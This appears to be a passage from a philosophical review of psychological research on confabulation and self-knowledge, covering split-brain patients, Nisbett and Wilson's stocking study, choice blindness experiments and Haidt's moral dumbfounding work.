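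Pinto and Volz both co-wrote the review with de Haan and colleagues, so the points the group treats as settled carry some weight. They agree that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view. When patients in the early studies said that they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they saw something but could not identify it. Besides cueing, the group considers two other possible explanations for the unity that remains after surgery. Information may travel through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side. They also agree that the evidence does not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

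Bekir and colleagues, whose team includes Gazzaniga and Volz, have since defended the classical picture with results from new patients. When they touched TJ's fingers, she could indicate the correct spot with the same hand on all 26 trials, but could find the matching spot on the other hand on only 4 of 30. The two other patients with complete cuts showed a similar pattern. However, most of the tests had very few trials. One man named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because the result just missed statistical significance. Five trials are too few to distinguish a patient with no access from one with some. The tests also mostly required patients to count, name or match things, which Pinto's side accepts is often difficult after the operation. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the dispute suggests.

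The most surprising patient Bekir and colleagues tested was BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back of the callosum. They expected his hemispheres to share visual information but not touch, yet he passed every test. He matched touches from one hand to the other on all ten trials and named four of five objects placed in his left hand. Brain scans by Santander and colleagues (2025) also found that activity in his two hemispheres was coordinated much as it is in healthy people. BT was tested about six years after his operation, and some similar patients tested within months of theirs had shown deficits, so his brain may have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres. His is a single case, but it suggests that speech can draw on both hemispheres through a very small connection.

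Whether P.S. had one mind or two affects what he got wrong. If he had two, the one that spoke was explaining a choice the other had made, and its mistake was to claim that choice as its own. His case would then be an odd model for a diner who misunderstands why she tipped as she did. If he had one mind with divided perception, he made the choice himself and was wrong about why, which is much closer to ordinary confabulation. In that case he may also have known that something had flashed on the left without knowing what it was, which would make his confidence about the chicken shed harder to excuse.

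### From P.S. to people with intact brains

On either view, P.S. shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation of a choice without any access to its cause. Nothing in his manner revealed this lack of access, and presumably nothing in his own experience did either. So the fact that a healthy person's explanation came to her at once and felt right doesn't show that she knows why she acted, since P.S. could have said the same of his.

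P.S.'s case doesn't show how often healthy people are in his position. Their hemispheres share information constantly, and if BT is typical, even a remnant of the callosum is enough to prevent the gap that the experimenters exploited. P.S.'s ignorance also differed from that of a voter swayed by ballot order. He did not know about the snow scene, and would surely have cited it if he had. The voter can see the whole list but doesn't know that its order affected her choice. Finding out how common her kind of ignorance is requires experiments on healthy people, such as those in which shoppers explain their preference among identical stockings.

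The snow scene also differs from ballot order in not being a defeater, which matters for Doris. P.S. would have accepted it as a reason for his choice, since his task was to find a matching card and a shovel goes well with snow. He confabulated even though his choice had a good reason behind it, so a false self-explanation is not a reliable sign that the real cause was irrational. Anyone who denies that P.S. acted as an agent when he chose the shovel can therefore point only to his ignorance of that reason.

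Even that ignorance is hard to establish. P.S. could spell out answers with his left hand that he could not speak. If the experimenters had given him the Scrabble letters and put the question to his right hemisphere, he might have spelled "snow", correctly explaining the choice he had just explained falsely aloud. The accuracy requirement gives no way to decide which of two conflicting answers would count as his.

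## Identical stockings and mistaken accounts of why one chose

P.S. could not have said why his left hand pointed to a shovel, because his speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene. Healthy people can also give mistaken accounts of their choices. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers comparing goods on a table to explain their choices. The shoppers answered confidently but left out something that had affected what they chose. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that they explain themselves much as they would explain a stranger.

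### Four pairs of stockings

Passers-by in a shop took part in what they thought was a consumer survey. They looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained why. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978 as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. With 52 participants, that means about 21 chose the rightmost pair and only 6 the leftmost. If position made no difference, a spread this uneven would occur in only one or two such surveys in a hundred.

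None of the shoppers mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether it might have influenced them, virtually everyone said no, often with a worried look, as if they doubted the interviewer's sanity. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

They found a similar bias when 378 people chose among four *different* nightgowns. This study is less famous but arguably matters more for agency. Someone who has to name the best of four identical pairs of stockings can only choose arbitrarily, so position doesn't displace a better reason. With the nightgowns, position may have led some people to pass over one they would otherwise have preferred. Nisbett and Wilson give no figure for the nightgowns, and they imply that the effect was smaller.

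### Explanations that sound plausible

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. Suppose someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may just have applied the general rule that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, after checking that none of his enemies came, instead of searching his memory for what produced his enjoyment. Such rules can come from his culture or his own experience. When no rule fits, he may look for a cause that resembles the effect. For example, the weave of a stocking sounds like a reason to think it well made, but its place on a table does not.

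This theory predicts that people will overlook influences that seem implausible and report plausible ones that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson found both errors. In one study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but when asked why they had thought of Tide, they said it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

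People do not always choose the more flattering explanation. Some students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was warm, while others watched one in which he was cold. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and found his accent and appearance more irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected their view of his accent, and said that his accent had made them dislike him. Doris suspects that wishful thinking causes many mistaken self-reports, but it can hardly explain this one, because the students' explanation reflected worse on them than the truth did.

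The psychologist Norman Maier had reported a similar mistake in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one while reaching for the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he brushed against a cord and set it swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other. Fewer than a third said his hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint with the solution and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

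Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they had dismissed did matter. The psychologists' own theories about what influences people were about as unreliable as their subjects'.

### What observers guess

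If people explain themselves by applying shared theories, an observer who knows the same theories should give the same explanations, whether right or wrong. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and in whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

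The researchers calculated the real effect of each detail by comparing ratings by women who had read about it with ratings by those who had not. They then measured how closely the readers' average estimates followed the real effects across the five details. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in step with the effects, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there was no such relation.

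| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects, since it is common knowledge that good credentials make a person seem clever. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson infer that even a correct report is not evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess would be.

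Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that this comparison is confounded, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader might know what influenced her while an observer guesses it correctly. This is a fair reply about the intelligence ratings, but it works less well for the other ratings. There, readers and observers made much the same mistakes, which is good reason to suspect that their answers had a common source.

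The figures are less reliable than they look. Each correlation rests on only five points, one for each detail, so a value near zero is compatible with quite a strong relation. Averaging also hides what individuals know. If a reader correctly reports that beauty sways her more than it sways most people, the group mean doesn't show that she was right. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised the statistical tests behind several of these studies. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

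### Were the shoppers wrong?

The shoppers denied that position had affected them, though their choices suggest that it had. But their denial may have been true in one sense. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people examined the stockings from left to right and, as shoppers often do, held off choosing until they had seen more. Smith and Miller, and later the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), argue that, if so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. A shopper who reacted to each pair as she came to it was not responding to its place on the table.

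A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a shopper compares the first two pairs, finds no difference, and tosses a coin to pick a favourite. She then compares her favourite with the third pair, and the winner with the fourth, tossing a coin each time. The last pair has a 50% chance of being chosen, because its selection depends on only one toss. The third has a 25% chance, because its selection depends on two, and the first and second have a 12.5% chance each. These figures are not far from what Wilson and Nisbett recorded, even though the shopper in the model never favours the right over the left.

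Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, she feels each pair, and random variation in her sense of touch makes the last pair seem slightly finer. If she then says that she chose it because it felt finer, she has correctly reported what moved her. She is mistaken only about the stockings, as a laboratory test could show. But another shopper who gave the same answer would be confabulating if she had no such impression until the interviewer asked. We cannot use Wilson and Nisbett's results to distinguish the two cases.

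*Telling Just What We Know (2025)* makes a related complaint, that researchers have confused the decision process with its causes. A person might introspect accurately on her deliberation and still have no idea what started or swayed it. This may well defend introspection against the stocking study, but it helps the accuracy requirement less. A shopper who knew her own deliberation perfectly would still not know that she would probably have praised another pair if someone had rearranged the table.

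A shopper would need more than introspection to know that the position of the stockings affected her choice. She saw them in only one order, so she had nothing to compare her choice with. Wilson and Nisbett discovered the effect by counting the choices of 52 people. Blaming one shopper for missing it is a little like blaming a smoker for not discovering from her own cough that smoking causes cancer.

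The questions may also have encouraged invention. Asking which pair is *best* implies that they differ, and someone who has just picked one will want to give a sensible reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed methods for studying thought through speech, argued that people report most reliably when they say what they are thinking during a task. Asking them later *why* they did something invites them to infer an answer. Forgetting can't explain much of what the shoppers said, though, because the interviewers asked straight after each choice. If the shoppers were guessing, it was probably because they had never been aware of the cause.

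Experiments that swap people's choices avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter knows which item each person picked before asking them to defend a different one. In *Choice Blindness*, Johansson (2006) considers this method a significant advance on Nisbett and Wilson's.

### Attempts to find the position effect again

The preference for the right is less reliable than the fame of the stocking study suggests. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues tested it in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* because philosophers had used it in a dispute over how people predict one another's choices. Nakajima and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They also cite an experiment by Arie Kruglanski and others in which passers-by favoured the rightmost athletic socks, but only under time pressure. Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets preferred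 the middle. When a product filled three rows of a shelf, they took 52% of their items from the middle row.

Nakajima and colleagues repeated Christenfeld's study in Japan and found a bias to the right. Shoppers took 29% of their items from the rightmost of four rows of identical products and 21% from the leftmost, a much smaller gap than in the stocking study. Diners in a university cafeteria took roughly twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left. Neither group was judging quality, so the results bear only indirectly on the stocking study.

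Nakajima and colleagues think the hand people used may explain which stockings they chose. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and others, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly for monitoring, which led them to take items from a shelf with the other hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. If something similar happened with the stockings, which nobody has shown, the order of inspection may have had little to do with the choice, and the shoppers' reasons look more like rationalizations of where they had reached.

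### Feeling that one caused a movement

The shoppers were right that they had made a choice, even if they were wrong about why. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) argued that even the feeling of having done something is partly an inference. They proposed that people feel they willed an action when they think of it shortly beforehand, the thought matches what happens, and there is no other obvious cause.

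They tested the timing in an experiment called "I Spy", with 51 students. Each student sat opposite someone who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a screen full of little pictures. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and each rated the stop on a scale from having allowed it to happen to having intended it. The students wore headphones and occasionally heard the name of an object on the screen, such as "swan".

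On some trials the accomplice had instructions to stop the cursor on the swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. When the word came five seconds or one second before the stop, students' ratings were on average somewhat above the middle of the scale, towards having intended the stop. When it came 30 seconds before or one second after, the average ratings were below the middle.

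The experiment shows that a well-timed thought can strengthen someone's sense of having intended a movement, but not that people are generally deceived about what they do. The ratings stayed fairly close to the middle, which is reasonable when two people are pushing the same board and neither can tell who stopped it. The scale also let students report only a mixture of allowing and intending the stop, not that the other person had caused it. Wegner went on to argue that conscious will is an illusion, but critics have pointed out that misjudging authorship in a contrived case doesn't show that intentions never cause actions, just as a visual illusion doesn't show that nobody ever sees.

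Later studies have mostly varied the task instead of repeating it. In 2005 Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner had people press a key to stop a square moving quickly around a screen, while a computer controlled another square. When the experimenters briefly flashed the final position just before the stop, people felt more strongly that they had caused the square to stop there. This supports the idea that expecting an outcome contributes to the feeling of having produced it, but the participants again had no good way of telling who was responsible. The shoppers in the stocking study did not face that uncertainty, because nobody else could have made their choice.

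### What people report accurately

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain their own reactions accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and when there are few other plausible causes. Someone who is hit by a stranger, for example, will know why he dislikes the stranger. Explanations should be worse when the cause is the order of items, a comparison with something seen just before, another person's tone of voice, or the absence of something, such as a friendly greeting.

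Nisbett and Wilson also discuss research on professionals who weigh several pieces of information at once. Stockbrokers rated shares using indicators such as growth and earnings, and clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores. Researchers worked out from these judgments how much weight each person had given to each indicator, then asked for the person's own estimate. A 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein emphasised serious discrepancies between the estimated and actual weights, but Nisbett and Wilson were struck that nearly all the studies found some agreement. They suspected that the professionals were reciting what their training had taught them. To check, they proposed asking people for their weights before they judged any cases, or asking what weights a typical colleague would use.

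In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2023), Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and Molly Crockett asked people to make many choices between options that differed in several respects, then compared each person's account of how she had chosen with a model fitted to her choices. Suppose, for example, that a renter repeatedly chooses between flats that differ in rent and in travelling time to work. If she regularly pays up to £100 more a month to save 20 minutes a day, but no more, then a minute of daily travel matters to her about as much as £5 of monthly rent. A standard model gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the difference between the two flats on that attribute, and adds the results. The larger the total in favour of one flat, the more likely she is to choose it. The researcher finds the weights that best predict her choices and checks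 whether they match what she says.

Morris and colleagues found that people's reports often matched the weights fitted to their choices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generally ignorant of how they choose. The design also avoids several weaknesses of the older studies. It compares each person's report with her own behaviour rather than a group average, and because the attributes vary from choice to choice, she has a chance to notice what difference they make. People also aren't taught how many pounds a minute of commuting is worth, so an accurate report is less likely to be repeated common knowledge. Morris later helped apply the method to language models.

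A sceptic could reply that the renter has no special access to her own mind. She may know from long experience that she hates trains, or have noticed a pattern in her choices as a friend might. This objection matters a great deal to the dispute over introspection, but less to the accuracy requirement, which does not specify how she must come to know her motives. Even if Nisbett and Wilson's theory is entirely correct, people could still meet the requirement much of the time, because shared theories and knowledge of one's own habits often give the right answer.

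But the evidence for accuracy comes mainly from causes that people would readily defend. Rent and travelling time are good reasons for choosing a flat, and the experimenters listed such attributes for people to consider. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will usually miss Doris's defeaters, because a factor that would not justify a choice often seems unlikely to have caused it. The renter may report the weight she gives to rent quite accurately without knowing that she also favours whichever flat appears on the right of the screen. If the researcher leaves position out of the model, her report can match her fitted weights almost perfectly while the defeater goes unnoticed.

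## Swapped photographs and the defence of a choice one did not make

Wilson and Nisbett could show that position had affected shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found a way to overcome this limitation. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people answered as if they had chosen it. The Lund group called this choice blindness, the failure to notice that what is presented as one's choice is not what one chose.

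### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. A swap went like this:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs. Behind each he had hidden a second card showing the other face.
2. The participant pointed to the face she preferred.
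3. He laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across to her, covering the one she had chosen with his sleeve.
4. About two seconds after the faces had disappeared, she picked up the card and he asked her to explain her choice.

Each person judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. He also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

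Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 gave some sign of noticing 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Detection was no better with five seconds than with two, but somewhat better with unlimited time. Even with unlimited time and fairly dissimilar faces, people caught no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened.

The interview that followed began with general questions, such as whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd. The experimenter then asked participants who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice if someone swapped the photographs in this way. Of those who had missed all three swaps, 84% said that they would. Finally, the experimenter revealed the trick, and anyone who then claimed to have noticed something like it could look through the photographs and pick out the suspicious ones. Counting these later detections,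 participants caught at most 26% of the swaps.

Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. Their result is about what people notice when they have no reason to expect a trick. Simple inattention to the pictures is unlikely to explain the missed swaps, because in an earlier computer version, eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing, and they still caught only 37% of the swaps.

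### What people said about the wrong face

Many of the explanations would have fitted either photograph. Someone who says "she has a nice face" may be giving a true account of the original choice. Other explanations mentioned something that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues give the example "I chose her because she had dark hair", from someone who had chosen a blonde. Still others fitted only the original choice, as when a person holding a photograph of a solemn woman says he chose her because she smiled.

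The dark-hair explanation has to be false, because the experimenter saw the participant choose a blonde. A shopper who praised the feel of a stocking might at least have been right about her own impression of it. The card trick lets researchers identify a particular person who gave a false reason on a particular trial, which they could not do with the stockings. They still do not know the true reason. The participant may have liked the blonde's smile, or favoured whichever photograph was on the left.

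Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap then compared the two sets of explanations. They found no significant difference in how emotional, detailed or confident people sounded, how often they laughed, or how often they could give no reason. After a swap, people were more likely to question their own motives, but they did so in only 5% of their explanations. Johansson reports that the group later compared the words people used and their meanings, and again found very few differences.

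### Jam, tea and pensions

Faces are hard to describe, and choosing between photographs of strangers has no consequences. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) therefore set up a tasting stand in a supermarket and asked 180 customers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each container had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. After each sample, an experimenter closed the container and secretly turned it over. When customers went back to their favourite to explain what they liked about it, they were tasting or smelling the other product.

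Customers objected at once to 14% of the swaps, for jam and tea alike. The total rises to about a third if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed, or who remarked only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango and Pernod tea, customers caught no more than a fifth of the swaps at once and fewer than half overall. Hall and colleagues had promised half the customers their chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea those expecting a gift caught fewer swaps, 20% against 46%.

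*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports an experiment on pensions, which matter more than jam. Ninety-eight people read brochures from five fictional pension companies and built a portfolio of three to six funds from each. The money was imaginary, but people spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio. An experimenter then showed them the portfolio on a screen and asked them to explain it. In two of the five portfolios, the experimenter had replaced one fund, first with a similar one and later with one that carried a very different level of risk.

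People detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of these changes. The figure is a range because the experiment ended for anyone who caught the first change, so McLaughlin and Somerville had to estimate how many of them would have caught the second. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of detection by about four percentage points.

In 115 cases, someone explained a portfolio without noticing the change. About 20% of these explanations contradicted the original choice. For example, one person who had chosen a cautious bond fund with no particular region said that investing in Asia and the Pacific was an attractive idea. But 62% described the fund the person had originally chosen. One participant who was shown a biotechnology fund said that it invested in European government bonds, which was true of the fund it had replaced. This person missed the swap but may well have given the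 right reason for the original choice.

### Whether people really fail to notice

A participant who realises she is holding the wrong photograph may keep quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter of a mistake. Hall and colleagues reply that shoppers feel free to say that a second spoonful tastes different. They add that once the experimenters had revealed the trick, politeness would have encouraged people to claim they had noticed it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that most people were pretending, but it is less convincing about someone with a vague doubt, who might easily decide that the mistake was her own.

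*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested how much trust in the experimenter affects whether people report a swap. Students chose between faces on a computer, and two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error partway through. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that the problem was beyond him. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

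Two further experiments, one online with 442 people, also found an effect that soon faded. In both, people who doubted the researchers were slightly more likely to report swaps that had not happened. That suggests their doubts made them more willing to blame the researchers, rather than better at noticing changes. Some people evidently stay quiet because they trust the researcher, but most swaps went unreported even when the researcher seemed incompetent.

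Weak preferences may also explain part of the effect. A person who finds two faces equally attractive has little reason to protest when she gets the other one, and no strong preference to be mistaken about. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The similarity of the faces made no difference in the original experiment, but supermarket customers caught more swaps between the least similar products than between the most similar. Indifference is unlikely to explain every missed swap, because customers who missed one had found the two samples easy to tell apart and were as confident in their choice as customers who got what they had chosen.

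The most serious challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025), which reports two computer experiments. The researchers swapped 8 of 30 choices and left each picture on the screen for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Meanwhile, they measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, they revealed the swaps and asked participants to find the affected pairs on a sheet. Participants recognised many swaps they had not mentioned at the time, especially in the first experiment, which used colour photographs instead of faces.

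| Study | What was swapped | Reported at once | Including later detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, by hand | 13% | up to 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam and tea | 14% | about 33% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 25% | 28.5–37.2% |
| Marchant and colleagues, group with no fake error | Faces, on screen | 18% | not given |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs, on screen | 56% | 92% |
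| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces, on screen | 60% | 72% |

Ten of the 41 people who saw colour photographs never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. They later picked out an average of 6.7 of the 8 swaps, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues call this covert detection.

Recognising a swap afterwards does not prove that someone noticed it at the time. A person might remember choosing a lake and explaining a mountain, but realise that the photographs had been swapped only on hearing about the trick. This cannot explain most of the results with colour photographs, though, because 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before anyone told them. The evidence from faces is much weaker, because people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps that they had not reported, and wrongly picked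 about two other pairs each.

The pupil measurements are also ambiguous. Pupils widened at swapped pictures even when people said nothing, but they also widen with mental effort. According to Grassi and colleagues, Philip Pärnamets and others found the same widening in 2023 and attributed it to effort without awareness. The crucial cases are the swaps that people neither reported nor recognised later. In these cases, the widening was statistically significant with faces but not with colour photographs, for which there were only 16 usable trials.

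The number of swaps probably explains part of the gap between these results and the original ones. People became more likely to speak up as the swaps mounted, and only 24% reported the first swapped colour photograph, though 76% recognised it later. The Lund interview may also have missed some detections, because only people who had already said they noticed something looked through the photographs again. The low rates in the early studies are therefore good evidence that people rarely object to a swap, but weaker evidence that they rarely notice one.

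Outside the laboratory, many people seem to miss swaps altogether. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians picked someone out of a lineup and were then shown a different person as their choice. About 68% did not object at the time, and about 40% did not report noticing the swap even in a questionnaire afterwards. Those who had identified the right person were more likely to notice in the end, which suggests people with a clearer memory of whom they chose are harder to fool.

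In a study that Marchant and colleagues cite, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had an interviewer guide some participants through recalling how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for those without such help. Many people who accept the wrong photograph therefore have the information that would expose the swap, but do not use it when asked to explain their choice. This gives reflectivists some support, since careful reflection made people more accurate. However, the detection rates concern only whether people remember *which* face they chose, which is easier to check than whether they remember *why*.

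### Whether ordinary explanations are invented too

Accounts of choice blindness often conflate the claim that people fail to notice when someone swaps their choice with the claim that they invent explanations even for choices nobody has tampered with. The second claim would matter far more for agency, because people rarely have their choices swapped in ordinary life.

Explanations given after a swap look much like ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues suggested that, on a "radical reading", this casts suspicion on all such explanations, so that confabulation might be the norm and truthful reports the exception that needs proof. But the resemblance doesn't show that ordinary explanations are confabulated, just as a forgery that looks like a real banknote doesn't show that other notes are forged. The photograph study is good evidence that confidence, detail and fluency are poor signs of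 a true explanation, in healthy people as well as in P.S.

The resemblance between explanations of swapped and ordinary choices is also less impressive than it sounds. Explanations of ordinary choices averaged 33 characters in Swedish, about the length of "She looked happy and had nice eyes," which leaves little room for differences to appear. And if most people who miss a swap are describing their original choice, as they were in the pension study, they are giving ordinary explanations, so the resemblance is to be expected.

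A swap may also cause invention that would not otherwise occur. A participant who trusts the experimenter and hears "Why did you choose her?" has to find an answer that fits the card she is holding. If it is the wrong card, her real reason may not fit, so she looks for another, which she would not need to do on an ordinary trial. Some participants also invent reasons knowingly. Of the ten people in the colour-photograph experiment who noticed swaps and kept quiet, eight said that they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

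To test the second claim, researchers need to know what influenced the choices they did not tamper with. Morris and colleagues identified the influences on other kinds of choice and found that people's reports were often accurate. So choice blindness gives little support to the claim that ordinary explanations are *generally* invented, and there is some good evidence against that claim. It is very plausible that people sometimes invent reasons for their real choices without knowing it, but the stocking and word-pair experiments support this weaker claim better than the swapped photographs do.

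The order of events also limits what choice blindness can show about agency. The participant pointed to the blonde before anyone swapped the photographs. If she did so because she liked the blonde's smile, she acted on a reason she would accept, and a false remark about dark hair a few seconds later doesn't change that. The experiment identifies no defeater behind her original choice. A false explanation does more damage when it guides what a person does next. Researchers have explored this possibility by reversing people's answers to moral and political surveys. If the investor who chose a cautious bond fund then signed for the Asian fund, he would be acting on a preference he mistakenly believed he had held all along.

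## Moral judgments that people maintain without being able to justify them

In studies of moral dumbfounding, people run out of reasons for a moral judgment but keep it anyway, whereas people who don't notice that a photograph they chose has been swapped can usually give reasons for preferring the new one. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt took moral dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, people rationalize their moral judgments as commonly as shoppers rationalize their choice between pairs of stockings.

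### Julie and Mark

Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and agree not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Was it OK for them to have sex?

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put this question to about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia (later accounts give 30 or 31). *The causal cognition of wrong doing* lists the study's other tasks. In one story, a laboratory worker takes home part of a corpse and eats it. In another, a man called Heinz has to steal to save his wife's life. This story served as a comparison because the researchers expected students to reason calmly about it. The experimenter also asked students to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign a document giving him their soul after their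 death.

An interviewer then played devil's advocate. If students mentioned inbreeding, he pointed out that the siblings had used contraception, and if they said the siblings would be hurt, he replied that the story ruled this out. The researchers defined dumbfounding as the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". As signs of it, they looked for confusion, abandoned arguments, bare assertions such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and admissions of having no reason.

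At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, 32% did, a change of about four people in this small sample. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) take the remaining 68% as the study's implied rate of dumbfounding. That figure is surely too high, since it includes everyone who still disapproved, even those who thought they had a good reason.

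Lund University's psychology department issued the study as a 29-page report, and no journal published it. Still, for almost two decades it was the only direct evidence for a phenomenon that moral psychologists often discussed.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used dumbfounding to support a general theory of moral judgment. Suppose Ruth hears that a neighbour reads his teenage daughter's messages, and discusses it with her friend Sam. The model has six links:

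1. *Intuitive judgment.* Ruth feels at once that the neighbour is in the wrong. The judgment comes to her without any steps that she is aware of.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She then searches for arguments that support the judgment she has already made.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She tells Sam that the girl will never trust her father again. If this changes Sam's mind, it does so by giving him a new intuition, perhaps because he imagines the girl's humiliation.
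4. *Social persuasion.* Sam may also come to disapprove simply because Ruth does, without hearing any argument.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* Occasionally, Ruth may reason her way to a conclusion that overrides her intuition.
6. *Private reflection.* While thinking the matter over, she may put herself in the father's place and have a second intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt treats the first four links as the core of the model and thinks the last two operate less often. Sam can influence Ruth in the same ways she influences him, so the model allows moral judgments to change in response to reasons, mostly reasons that one person offers another.

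Dumbfounding fits the first two links of Haidt's model. If a student had condemned Julie and Mark because of the danger of inbreeding, learning about the contraception should have weakened her judgment. But the interviewer was also attempting reasoned persuasion, and he mostly failed. Haidt can say that the interviewer's arguments gave the students no new intuition. Unless someone measures the intuitions separately, however, the model can explain a successful argument and a failed one equally well.

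Haidt describes the intuition about Julie and Mark as a flash of revulsion. The evidence that disgust drives moral judgment has since weakened. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies in which researchers induced disgust and then asked for moral judgments. Disgust shifted the judgments by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias. Most of those studies, though, induced disgust with something unrelated to the behaviour being judged, whereas in Julie and Mark's case the behaviour itself disgusts people.

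### Whether the students had reasons after all

Haidt's argument works only if students accepted that nobody was harmed. Royzman and colleagues doubted this and asked 24 undergraduates how believable they found parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The undergraduates found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

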